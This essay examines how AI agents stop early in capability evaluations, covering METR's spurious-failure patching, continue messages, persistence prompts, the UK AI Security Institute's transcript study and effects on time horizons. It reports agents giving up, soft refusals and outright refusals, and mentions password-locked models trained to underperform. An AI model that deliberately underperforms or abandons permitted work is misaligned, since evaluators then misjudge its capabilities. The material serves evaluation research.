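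METR guards against overstatement mainly by setting criteria for calling a failure of disposition spurious. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct the failure. It should be possible to train GPT-4 to identify examples with high accuracy. The failure should also recur, mostly in the same direction, as when a model always underestimates how hard tasks are. A model that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens it needs has a real failure, because there is no consistent bias to correct.

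Check-ins pass these tests easily. Anybody can recognize "Shall I go ahead?" and answer it without knowing anything about databases or cryptography. Early submission is harder to judge. A layperson can see that "fence" was unsupported, but on a difficult research task only an expert may be able to tell whether the evidence was sufficient. METR tested whether a model could detect unsupported conclusions, and GPT-4 Turbo identified all 20 examples. But the last action was unsupported in all 20, so a detector that always answered "unsupported" would have scored the same. The test didn't measure how often GPT-4 Turbo would object to a sound answer.

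METR said in March 2024 that it had not carried out a full evaluation by this method, and that it had no experimental confirmation that the classes in its scheme were natural clusters or behaved as it expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The later GPT-4o patching experiment is some evidence for the scheme, but it tested one type of mistake in ten runs.

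The method can also underestimate a model's capability. METR points out that some limitations are easy to fix but never show up as a distinct failure that an evaluator could patch. For example, a technique might make the model reason a little better throughout. METR's suggested safeguards include asking another team to try to improve the score, and testing the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to act less capable unless it sees a password. A good procedure should recover the model's full score without the password. METR did not make this test a firm requirement.

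For a safety evaluation I think METR's lean towards overestimation is defensible, as long as readers see the unrepaired score too.

 

Missing a dangerous capability could do far more harm than taking precautions against one that isn't there. The case for correcting spurious failures is strongest for check-ins. Answering "yes" gives the agent no new information about the task, and an automatic continue message can do the same job without anyone reading the transcript. Screening submissions gives the agent more help. In the patching experiment, the agent never saw the actions that METR rejected, but a person who knew the run had failed decided which answers it could submit, which is help that an agent working alone wouldn't have.

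## 2024 to 2025: telling the agent to continue, and what transcripts show about the results

When METR patched a failed run, a person had to read the transcript and find where the agent went wrong. Nobody can do that for thousands of runs, so evaluators and developers also built fixes that didn't require anyone to read transcripts. By the end of 2025 they had four main kinds. A scaffold could keep the run open until the agent submitted an answer, reply to the agent in place of the user, or call another model to judge whether the agent had finished. The fourth kind, and the easiest to add, was a line in the prompt telling the agent not to stop.

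### Submit tools and continue messages

An early version of the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect had a built-in loop that queried the model again only when its last output contained a tool call. The later standard agent waits for a submit call instead. As the UK AI Security Institute describes it, the loop works like this:

1. The scaffold queries the model.
2. If the output contains an ordinary tool call, the scaffold executes it, adds the result to the conversation and returns to step 1.
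3. If the output contains a call to the submit tool, the run ends. If the evaluator has allowed several attempts, the grader scores the answer first, and a wrong answer sends the agent back to step 1.
4. If the output contains no tool call, the scaffold adds a continue message and returns to step 1.

The loop also ends when the conversation fills the context window, unless the evaluator has set the scaffold to trim or summarize it.

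The default continue message begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement" and then asks the agent to call submit if it believes it has completed the task. It doesn't name the task, so the scaffold can send it unchanged in every run.

Continue messages should work best on an agent that forgot to keep going. If the agent announced a command and didn't run it, querying it again may be enough, and if it asked "Shall I go ahead and fix it?", the message serves as a yes. But the message gives no new ideas to an agent that has run out of them. That agent may write another summary, or it may follow the second half of the message and submit a guess. With the default single attempt, a guess ends the run, so a continue message could turn a check-in into an early submission.

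It's also easy to remove the protection by accident. An evaluator might turn off the submit tool because the grader inspects files and the agent has no answer to submit. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the standard agent then reverts to ending the run at the first output without a tool call. Some products now make the submit tool's distinction between stopping and finishing. GitHub's Copilot coding agent, for example, has separate signals for an idle session and a completed task.

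### A simulated user with one reply

OpenHands is an open-source framework for coding agents. Its *Evaluation Harness* describes evaluation code in which a function plays the missing user. If the agent issues a command or a piece of code, the scaffold executes it and returns the result. If the agent writes a message, the scaffold calls the function and returns its reply. The agent continues until it finishes or reaches a maximum number of steps.

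For SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects, the function has essentially one reply. It begins "Please continue working on the task on whatever approach you think is suitable". It then says that to finish, the agent should send its answer as a message and run an exit command, and adds in capitals that the agent should never ask for human help.

The function bases its reply only on the number of earlier user messages, regardless of what the agent asked. Once there are two, it adds the command to run "if you want to give up". According to a comment in the code, this happens on the agent's third attempt to talk to the user, but it happens on the second if the original task description counts as a user message.

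Offering agents a way to end the run early saves money on those that would otherwise chat until their steps ran out. But the offer goes to the agents most likely to accept it. Two check-ins near the start could be enough to trigger it, with nearly all of the budget left.

A fixed reply can't settle a real ambiguity either. The agent repairing the export program might reasonably ask whether deleted customers belong in the file. If it is told to use whatever approach it thinks is suitable, it has to guess, and the hidden tests may require the other choice. In *SWE Interact*, a variant of the benchmark in OpenHands' code, GPT-4o plays the user instead. That is fairer to an agent with a good question, but it measures something else, because the replies can contain information that an agent working alone wouldn't have. OpenHands has since replaced its original evaluation code with a separate collection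 of benchmark programs.

### Asking another model whose turn it is

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, usually has a person at the keyboard, so the program can't reply "continue" to every message from the model. Google added a next-speaker check to catch cases where the model stopped before it had finished. The model went next if the last item in the conversation was the result of a tool call, or if its own last message was empty and so gave the user nothing to respond to. Otherwise, the program called a second model, by default a version of the small, fast Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether the user or the agent should speak next.

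Having a second model judge whose turn it is can separate two outputs that a program counting only tool calls would treat as identical. The agent should go next after "Now I'll run the tests", and the user should go next after "Which database should I use?" In an unattended evaluation, though, a correct judgment can leave the agent waiting for a user who isn't there. For example, it is the user's turn after "Shall I go ahead and fix it?" The check should therefore catch agents that stop after announcing their next step, but miss most check-ins.

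The second model can also make mistakes. If it gives the turn back to an agent that has finished, the agent may change working code. And every check requires another model call.

The check is on by default in an earlier version of Google's *Gemini CLI Configuration* and off by default in the later version, where a separate detector for infinite loops stays on. Newer models may need the check less, or the extra call may not have been worth the wait. Either way, an evaluator who updated the program without looking at its settings could have changed how often runs ended early.

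### Telling the model to persist

The other three fixes act after the model has stopped, but a prompt can act before. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, for a model released in April 2025, recommends three reminders for every agent prompt. The first, on persistence, tells the model to "please keep going until the user's query is completely resolved" before ending its turn. The second tells it to read files when unsure instead of guessing. The third, which is optional, tells it to plan before each tool call and reflect on the result.

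OpenAI says the reminders turn the model from a "chatbot-like state" into a more "eager" agent, and that they raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of SWE-bench tasks, by "close to 20%". The developer kangax describes the chatbot-like behavior in *Fast, Cheap, or Smart*. Before kangax found the guide, GPT-4.1 would often explain what to do instead of doing it.

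The 20% gain could be in percentage points or relative. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports a score of 54.6% for the model. If the gain was 20 percentage points, the score without the reminders was about 35%. If it was relative, the score was about 46%. Either would be a large improvement for a few added sentences, but the gain comes from all three reminders together, and only one of them is about stopping. In a separate comparison, OpenAI found that explicit planning raised the pass rate by 4%. Subtracting 4 from 20 doesn't give the effect of the persistence reminder, because the reminders may strengthen or duplicate each other. OpenAI also doesn't report how many times the model stopped early with and without the reminders.

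The full prompt behind OpenAI's best score is much more insistent than the three reminders. It tells the model never to end its turn without having solved the problem, and to "ACTUALLY make the tool call" after announcing one. It also says the problem can definitely be solved without the internet. That claim is fair for SWE-bench, where each issue has a known fix, but an evaluator can't truthfully make it about every task.

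In OpenAI's sample output for this prompt, the user reports only "Typerror...". The model replies that this is too vague to start debugging and says what it needs to find out, but in the same output it also calls a tool to list the project's files. Without that call, the reply would have been only a check-in, and a simple scaffold would have ended the run.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* addresses questions more directly. Its suggested wording includes "Do not ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions" and tells the model to choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it and document it for the user afterwards. GPT-5 asked this kind of question when it stopped early in *NL2Repo-Bench*. OpenAI also recommends raising the reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks and how readily it calls tools.

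The developers of Cursor, an AI code editor, tested GPT-5 before its release and found that it occasionally deferred to the user before acting. Part of their fix was to explain in the prompt that edits appear as proposals the user can reject, so the model should make a change and let the user judge it, and should almost never ask whether to proceed with a plan. This seems better than just telling the model to persist, because it removes the reason for asking. An evaluator could similarly tell the agent, if true, that the machine is disposable and that nobody will read its messages.

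Prompts like these can also go too far. Cursor's instruction to be thorough when gathering information had helped earlier models, but it led GPT-5 to run repeated, unnecessary searches on small tasks until Cursor softened the wording. Banning all questions also prevents useful ones. OpenAI advises developers to set a different threshold for each tool, so that an agent is much quicker to check with the user before making a payment or deleting a file than before running a search.

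OpenAI still recommended such reminders for newer models. Its *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide*, published in November 2025, warns that GPT-5.1 "may end prematurely" on long agentic tasks. OpenAI calls the behaviour "promptable" but gives no measurement. The guide suggests a prompt instructing the model to go ahead and do x if the user asks "should we do x?" and the answer is yes.

### When a request for updates ends the run

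Some prompts make agents stop early. Many developers ask an agent to say what it is about to do, partly so that a user can follow along. In September 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025) warned against asking for such messages, called preambles, from GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, saying this "will lead to the model stopping early". OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, which covers later models, extends the warning to upfront plans and other status updates.

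A likely explanation is that GPT-5-Codex does not normally write preambles. If nearly all the text it addressed to users in training came at the end of a turn, it would tend to follow such text with an end-of-turn marker. OpenAI doesn't offer this explanation, but it fits the contrast with GPT-5.1, which OpenAI trained to write updates as it works. OpenAI also suggests a prompt that asks GPT-5.1 for an update at least every six steps or eight tool calls. A sentence in a prompt that is harmless for one model can therefore end another model's run.

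This is awkward for evaluators who want to give every model the same prompt. Inspect's default system prompt describes the model as "a helpful assistant" and instructs it to say which tool calls it will use before it acts. That instruction could cause a model like GPT-5-Codex to stop early, and the continue message would then be needed to restart it.

For evaluations, OpenAI recommends turning up the model's autonomy or prompting for a "non-interactive" mode. The September prompt defines such a mode, in which the model must never ask for approval and must "persist and work around constraints". Copying the later product prompt unchanged would be riskier for an unattended run because it includes instructions to check in, though these are sensible with a user present. It tells the agent to stop and raise any clarifying questions if it keeps rereading the same files without clear progress, and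 to stop immediately and ask if it notices unexpected changes to the code.

OpenAI later changed the message format as well, so that GPT-5.3-Codex labels each message as commentary or a final answer. The scaffold has to send these labels back with the conversation history. OpenAI introduced them to prevent early stopping when the model is prompted to write preambles, and warns that performance can fall significantly if a scaffold drops them. OpenAI's later prompting advice still includes an instruction not to end the turn while the task is incomplete.

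None of these fixes handles all four endings of the export task. The table lists the likely effect of each fix, inferred from how the fix works.

| Ending | Continue message | OpenHands' fixed reply | Next-speaker check | Persistence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks "Shall I go ahead?" | Agent probably resumes | Agent probably resumes and asks less | Agent waits, since it is the user's turn | May prevent the question |
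| Describes the repair | Agent may carry it out | Agent may carry it out | Agent resumes if the text announces a next step | May prevent the stop |
| Submits after the first fix | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps if it makes the agent test its work |
| Reports progress and stops | Agent may resume or repeat the report | Agent may resume, repeat the report or accept the offer to give up | Depends on the second model's judgement | May prevent the stop |

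Only the prompt can do anything about early submission.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found in its transcripts

In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published its study of 6,390 cybersecurity runs that used two of these fixes. The system message told agents to work without user input and to be tenacious, and the scaffold sent continue messages. Each of the nine models made ten attempts at every task. The institute did not name the models, but labelled one developer's A1 to A4 and the other's B1 to B5, in order of release. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

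B4's results have to be set aside before looking at premature stopping, because it refused many tasks outright. About 30% of its transcripts ran to around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. B4 typically refused through the submit tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. The scaffold treated each refusal as a wrong answer and let the model try again, which left B4 with a nearly perfect rate of tool calls. The institute concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks it refused.

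Other models stopped prematurely through eventual soft refusals, in which a model tries the task and then disengages. The researchers noticed these in A1, B2 and B3 while reading failed runs. One of A1's farewells opened with "My dearest friend" and said at length that it could not continue without access to certain program files.

The clearest measure is the share of a model's outputs that contain a tool call. A model that works steadily in this scaffold should score close to 100%, as A2, A3 and A4 did. B1, B2 and B3 scored below 75%, so more than a quarter of their outputs did nothing on the machine and triggered a message telling the model to continue.

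The median message from A1, B2 and B3 was nearly 1,000 characters long, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. In the institute's plots of runs on ten tasks that no model had solved, long messages from A1, B2 and B3 became more common later in the run and tended to appear where tool calls were missing.

The institute had GPT-4.1 read the messages one at a time and report whether each contained a particular statement. It did this for ten failed runs per model, at a cost of about £30 per statement, and checked some of the results by hand. Between 20 and 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 contained a statement that the task could not be solved with the information provided, a request for more information, or instructions for the user. The rates for the newest models, A4 and B5, were negligible.

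Those are percentages of messages, so they don't show how often an agent decided to stop. An agent might work for 60 messages, give up, and then answer each of the next 40 "continue" messages with a request for more information. The scan would find such requests in 40% of the agent's messages, even though it stopped only once.

The result for A4 is also more convincing than the result for B5. A4 almost always called a tool, which supports the scan's result. More than 75% of B5's messages had no visible commentary, and the scan counted these empty messages as lacking the statement. B5 also did not always call a tool, so the scan may have missed a few silent stops. In addition, 10% of B5's transcripts contained an explicit ethical refusal, and 31% contained a warning about the developer's usage policy.

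### Open runs and stalled work

Continue messages kept the runs open. The failed runs in the scan lasted until the agents had used all 2.5 million tokens. But for B1, B2 and B3, the messages often did not restart the work.

These exchanges used up the budget faster than their length suggests, because the model rereads the whole conversation every time and the cap counts what it reads as well as what it writes. For example, an agent might give up with 2 million tokens left and a 20,000-token conversation. If each continue message and the farewell that follows add about 270 tokens, the budget runs out after about 68 exchanges. By then, nearly half of the conversation consists of continue messages and farewells, which is a poor context for any new attempt. The institute also suspected that these messages cluttered the context and may have made the agents perform worse.

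Continue messages also make early stopping harder to detect. In a simple scaffold, a large unspent budget is a good sign that the agent quit. With continue messages, an agent that quit near the start still uses all of its tokens, so its run looks like one that ran out of budget. The rate of tool calls is a better guide, but it can also mislead, as B4 shows, so an evaluator has to look at what the agent wrote and what its tool calls did.

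### How many solutions did soft refusals cost?

The institute did not rerun the same models with different prompts and compare their scores. It said that changing the system and continue messages might raise the rate of tool calls, but that it was unclear whether the models would then solve more tasks.

The cause is less certain on hard tasks. If no model solved a task in 90 attempts, an agent that gave up on it may have been right that it was stuck. Weak capability and doubt about whether the task was solvable could each explain why agents try first and disengage later. But asking the user for more information when the system message says the user will not respond looks like a habit from chat, so the causes probably overlap. The newest models' improvement doesn't separate these causes, because those models were more capable and also trained differently.

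The institute's headline measure also understates the effect, because it counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. An agent that would solve a task 40% of the time if it kept working, but gives up at random in half of its runs, succeeds in only 20% of them. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, however, falls only from 99% to 89%. Soft refusals would lower the score much more if they occurred on the same tasks every time, or if the score were based on the average run.

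## 2025: time horizon becomes the headline measure, and what early stops do to it

In the UK AI Security Institute's study, an agent that gave up on half of its attempts could still get credit for a task by solving it once. METR's time horizon is stricter because it counts every run. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and it soon became the headline result for each new model. Early stops usually lower the time horizon, but they can also raise it because of how METR fits a curve to the runs.

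### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks that take a person anywhere from a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, to about 30 hours. Professionals with around five years of experience attempted most of them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another four, the length is two hours. Researchers estimated the length when they had no usable human time.

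Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. A run either succeeds or fails, and on tasks with a continuous score the pass mark is roughly human performance. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the predicted success rate on tasks of length t. The number h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed results most likely, with less weight on each task from a large family of similar ones. METR (2026) also gives the horizon for any other success rate r, which is h × (1/r − 1)^(1/β). The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β).

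OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are rather than how long agents spend on them, and agents usually finish them much faster than people do.

Time horizon also informs safety judgements. In November 2025, METR used it to argue that OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and six more months of progress at the usual pace, posed a low risk of catastrophe. That argument would have been weaker if the agent's repeated early stops had made the measured horizon too low.

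### Published horizons already leave out the stops that METR fixed

METR chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on its development tasks before it launches the 1,000 or so runs behind a published horizon. If adding one line to the prompt then stops a model from asking for permission, the published horizon does not reflect that tendency.

So the useful comparison would be between the horizon before and after that fix. METR doesn't give one for check-ins in its description of the process, its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or its January 2026 announcement of a larger task suite. Any estimate of how much check-ins alone reduce the measured horizon therefore has to be calculated.

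The closest thing to a measurement of how early stops affect time horizons is a comparison of scaffolds. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports results for five models on the same tasks in METR's old evaluation software, Vivaria, and in Inspect. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. Both models had significantly higher success rates in Vivaria, which METR took as evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of check-ins, and on the new task suite o3's horizon was about the same in both (116 minutes in Vivaria, 119 in Inspect).

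Tuning also doesn't eliminate all early stops. Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by cause and attributed 8 of 31 GPT-4 failures and 16 of 32 o1 failures to "premature task abandonment". Failures from repeating an action that didn't work fell from 12 for GPT-4 to 2 for o1. The o1 failures came from harder tasks, so the higher share of abandonment doesn't show that o1 gave up more readily on the same work.

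Not every abandoned run would have succeeded if the agent had continued. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs, half of its failures are abandonments, and one in four of those would have succeeded with more work. Without the early stops, its success rate would be 56%, so stopping early loses about 11% of its potential successes. That makes 10% a reasonable starting point for a worked example, though the one in four is a guess.

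### If one run in ten stops, whatever the task

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. The log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), are 1.39 at 80% and 0 at 50%. The two horizons are about 2.4 doublings apart, so the log-odds fall by 0.57 with each doubling of task length, which makes β about 0.82.

Now suppose that a fraction q of runs at every task length ends in a fatal stop, meaning that the agent quits and nothing restarts it. If stops are equally likely in runs that would have succeeded and runs that would have failed, the observed success rate is

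(1 − q) × p(t).

With q = 0.1, the agent succeeds half the time only on tasks where it would otherwise have succeeded 0.5/0.9 = 56% of the time. This lowers the 50% crossing by a quarter, to about 123 minutes. The 80% crossing falls by more than half, from 30 minutes to about 13, because it now requires an underlying success rate of 89%.

With q = 0.2, the 50% crossing falls to about 87 minutes. The 80% crossing disappears, because an agent that stops early in a fifth of its runs would have to succeed in all the others to reach 80%. In general, the 50% crossing is h × (1 − 2q)^(1/β), which also disappears when half of the runs stop early.

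A recent model, after tuning, probably doesn't stop early at random in as many as 10% of runs. METR says that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random stops ended a tenth of runs, GPT-5 would get six successes in a row only 53% of the time (0.9⁶), even on tasks it could otherwise always do. To get perfect results on a third of the tasks, it would need to be otherwise perfect on about 63% of them. But it solved only about two thirds of the tasks even once, so almost none would be left on which it was unreliable for other reasons.

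*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across models. For 83% of pairs of an AI and a task, all runs had the same outcome, while a logistic model that treats runs as independent predicts about 60%. This is evidence against frequent random stops, but it is equally consistent with an agent that stops on the same tasks every time. The formula also covers that case, because an agent that always quits on a tenth of the tasks loses as many successes on average as one that quits at random in a tenth of its runs.

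### Fitting the curve again changes the answer

The figures above come from reading off where the success rate crosses 50% or 80%, whereas METR fits a new logistic curve to all the runs. A logistic curve has to approach 100% on very short tasks, but an agent with q = 0.1 never gets above 90%.

A failure affects the fit most when the predicted success rate was high. It lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the predicted rate was 99.9%, three times the 2.3 for a predicted rate of 90%. Failures on tasks with high predicted success rates make the whole curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon. Their effect on the 50% horizon depends on where that horizon lies among the tasks.

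The table shows this for two agents with the same β, one with a 162-minute horizon and an invented one with a 12-hour horizon. The refitted figures are based on eight equally weighted task lengths, spaced evenly on a log scale from 4 seconds to 17 hours.

| Agent and measure | No stops | 10% fatal stops, read directly | 10% fatal stops, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162-minute agent, 50% | 162 min | 123 min | 97 min |
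| 162-minute agent, 80% | 30 min | 13 min | 4 min |
| 12-hour agent, 50% | 12 h | 9 h | 20 h |
| 12-hour agent, 80% | 2.2 h | 57 min | 12 min |

The stronger agent loses a tenth of its runs to early stops, yet its measured time horizon rises by two thirds. Its horizon lies near the end of the task suite, so few longer tasks constrain the curve there. When failures on short tasks flatten the curve, its far end rises. The 162-minute agent avoids this because the suite has enough tasks longer than its horizon.

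METR found the same effect in real data. When it counted every run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. METR saw no substantial reduction in the 50% horizon for other models, probably because Opus 4.6 was closest to the upper limit of the task suite. Preventing a very strong model from stopping early on short tasks could therefore lower its published horizon.

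METR (2026) points out that a two-parameter curve can't fit the top and bottom of the success range separately. The refitted curve always crosses 80% somewhere, so an agent with q = 0.2 would still get an 80% horizon even though its success rate doesn't reach 80% at any task length.

One remedy is to let the curve level off below 100%. METR tried multiplying the predicted success rate by 0.995 to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, which is the formula above with q = 0.005. A lower ceiling, estimated for each model, would account for a higher constant rate of fatal stops (a ceiling of 0.9 for q = 0.1). But it would also account for careless mistakes, so the evaluator would still have to read transcripts to tell the two apart.

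### If the stops accumulate as tasks get longer

A constant q suits an agent that asks for approval of its first plan and then works without stopping. An agent that might check in at any point should lose a larger share of its long runs than of its short ones.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) recounts that in 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord found that a simple model explained METR's data well: an agent has a constant risk of failure per minute of human task time. Each agent then has a half-life H, like a radioactive substance, which is also its 50% horizon. Its success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/H).

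Separate risks add up in this model. Suppose an agent's ordinary errors alone would give it a half-life of 160 minutes, and fatal stops alone would give it 480. Then

1/160 + 1/480 = 4/480 = 1/120,

so the combined half-life is 120 minutes. The stops end only 1.4% of runs on ten-minute tasks, but they end 16% on two-hour tasks and half on eight-hour tasks. Both horizons fall by a quarter, the 80% one from about 52 minutes to 39. With a constant q, by contrast, the 80% horizon suffered far more than the 50% one.

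Ord's model doesn't fit GPT-5.1-Codex-Max well. It implies that the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, but the measured ratio is about 19%. Ord has since concluded that agents probably don't have a constant risk of failure, and that the risk falls as a task goes on. If so, stops might matter most near the beginning.

But Zhao shows that the data can't support that conclusion either. If half of all tasks had a half-life of 40 minutes and the other half had one of 640 minutes, the risk on each task would be constant. Yet 27% of runs would fail in the first 40 minutes and only 20% of the remaining runs would fail in the next 40, because many runs on the harder tasks would already have failed. Averaging across the tasks would therefore make it look as if agents become less likely to fail as a run goes on.

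Zhao also gives a quick test. If the 80% horizon on a logistic curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the risk within a task could be falling, constant or rising. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's ratio is below a quarter. Comparing repeated runs of the same task can narrow the possibilities, but only if the first part of a long task is as hard for the agent as a short task of the same length.

That assumption failed in Zhao's own experiments. In four preregistered tests on two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The models worked on generated exercises, not METR's tasks, and the longer lists in the prompt seem to have caused much of the drop. Still, an agent may behave differently from the start when a task looks long, and it might well ask for permission sooner. Recording when and why each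 run stopped would reveal this change, which a horizon curve can't show.

### What METR's token curve can and can't show

METR checked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a large enough token budget. The scaffold used more tokens per action than usual because OpenAI's interface couldn't return several candidate outputs at once, so METR allowed 32 million tokens per run, its highest budget up to then. It then plotted the time horizon against tokens used, counting runs still unfinished at each point as failures. METR found that the model made productive use of its budget, but gains beyond 5 million tokens were modest. It concluded that the models it had plotted were unlikely to benefit from larger budgets.

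That conclusion about budgets is sound, but we can infer little from it about early submission, because a bigger budget can't help a run that has already ended. Suppose that in 100 runs, 60 agents submit a correct answer within 2 million tokens and 40 submit a wrong guess within 1 million. The token curve would be flat from 2 million onwards, even if 20 of those 40 agents could have found the answer by testing their guess.

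For some models the curve rises again at the end. METR attributes this to the scaffold, which reminds the agent to submit when it is close to running out of tokens. These agents already had a passing answer but hadn't submitted it. This is the opposite of early submission, but it shows how much a score can depend on one automatic message about when to finish.

METR also read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found another kind of spurious failure, caused by flaws in the tasks. Some tasks assumed tools that the agent lacked, and others had ambiguous instructions. Leaving out seven flawed tasks raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warns that this procedure is highly biased because it checked only failed runs for flaws. GPT-5's horizon also rose by about 28%, so the flawed tasks barely affected the comparison between the two models.

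Fatal stops in about 9% of runs would produce a gap of the same size, before any refitting. Both figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fall well inside METR's 95% confidence interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

### Early stops beside the other errors

Analysts found several larger errors in 2026, many of them in the human task times. METR treats the length of each task as known, but Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the lengths are values supplied by an expert rather than times recorded from recruited engineers. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

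*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates how that uncertainty affects the horizons. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR also ignores people's failed attempts, although a failure suggests that the task takes longer than the times from successful attempts imply.

Random errors in METR's estimates of task length also inflate the time horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated. METR tried to correct for this, but the correction was very uncertain.

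| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal stops in 10% of runs | 24% lower read directly, 40% lower refitted, for a 162-minute agent | Worked example above |
| Mistake in METR's fitting method | Fixing it lowered recent models by up to 20% | METR |
| Choice of curve | Reasonable alternatives lower recent models by up to 35% | METR |
| Random error in task lengths | Correcting it might lower the best models by about 30% (0 to 60%) | METR |
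| Ignoring failed human attempts | Including them raises horizons by 28 to 47% | ErnestScribbler |
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | METR |
| Systematic error in human times | A factor of 2.3 either way | ErnestScribbler |

The 80% horizon is even less reliable. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% figures are off by an order of magnitude because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty.

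For older models, the effect of early stops also depends on how task difficulty rises with human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's linear relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible one, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. The change moved some horizons outside METR's confidence intervals. Where difficulty is flat, losing a few successes moves the 50% crossing a long way, so a modest number of early stops could have greatly shortened the horizon of an agent of GPT-4o's generation. GPT-4o's drop from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 between scaffolds may likewise reflect only a small change in its success rate.

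On this evidence, a 10% rate of early stops causes a moderate error in any single horizon, smaller than the uncertainty about human times and well within the published intervals. Early stops matter more when comparing two models, because stopping habits differ from model to model and the errors don't cancel. By contrast, if METR has overestimated how long the tasks take people, every model's horizon is too high but the ranking stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

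When METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 162 minutes, GPT-5's was 137. If 10% of the newer model's runs had failed because it stopped early, its measured horizon would have been 123 minutes or less, below GPT-5's.

A decline in early stops from one model generation to the next could also distort the trend. If an agent's q fell from 0.2 to 0, its 50% crossing would rise from 87 minutes to 162 without the agent getting any better at the work. That is 0.9 of a doubling, or about six months of apparent progress at the long-run rate. METR's tuning should remove much of this effect, but how much depends on how well the tuning works for each model.

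## November 2025 to February 2026: METR tests scaffolds built for interactive use

METR's published time horizons come mostly from two scaffolds designed for agents that work alone. Programmers usually use the same models through products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, whose developers expect a user to check in occasionally. METR says people sometimes doubt its results because so much work has gone into making these products good at software engineering. If the models do better in these products, METR's horizons are too low. But a product designed for interactive use might also encourage an agent to stop and wait for a user. METR ran the products on its own tasks to compare them with its usual scaffolds.

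### Two general scaffolds and two products

METR's simpler scaffold is called ReAct, after the 2022 pattern in which a model acts, reads the result and acts again. Before each action, the Triframe scaffold has an advisor suggest a strategy, several actors each propose an action, and several raters compare the proposals. It then executes only the highest-rated action. METR developed Triframe for o1-preview but considers it suited to reasoning models in general.

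Triframe could prevent some early stops. Suppose the agent repairing the export program has just fixed the first fault. One actor proposes submitting the code, another proposes asking whether to continue, and a third proposes running the program again. Triframe's raters can choose the third proposal, whereas ReAct carries out the only output the model produces. If each of three proposals independently had a 10% chance of being a check-in, all three would be check-ins in only one of every thousand steps on average (0.1³).

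The real benefit is probably smaller, because the proposals come from the same conversation and are likely to share mistakes. Raters that also assumed a user was present might prefer a proposal to check in. METR doesn't report how often the raters reject a check-in or a hasty submission.

Codex works much like ReAct and runs in a plain loop, but it has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code's main agent also runs in a loop, and it can start other agents to search the code or plan next steps. Both products have far more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tuned these products for their own models, whereas METR has not tuned ReAct or Triframe for any one model family.

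### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex

In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of less than an hour in Codex, the scaffold it is named after, compared with a main result of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold. The Codex estimate is below the main result's 95% confidence interval, which starts at 75 minutes. A simple scaffold that automatically summarized long conversations also seemed to do worse than METR's usual one, although METR had spent much less time refining it.

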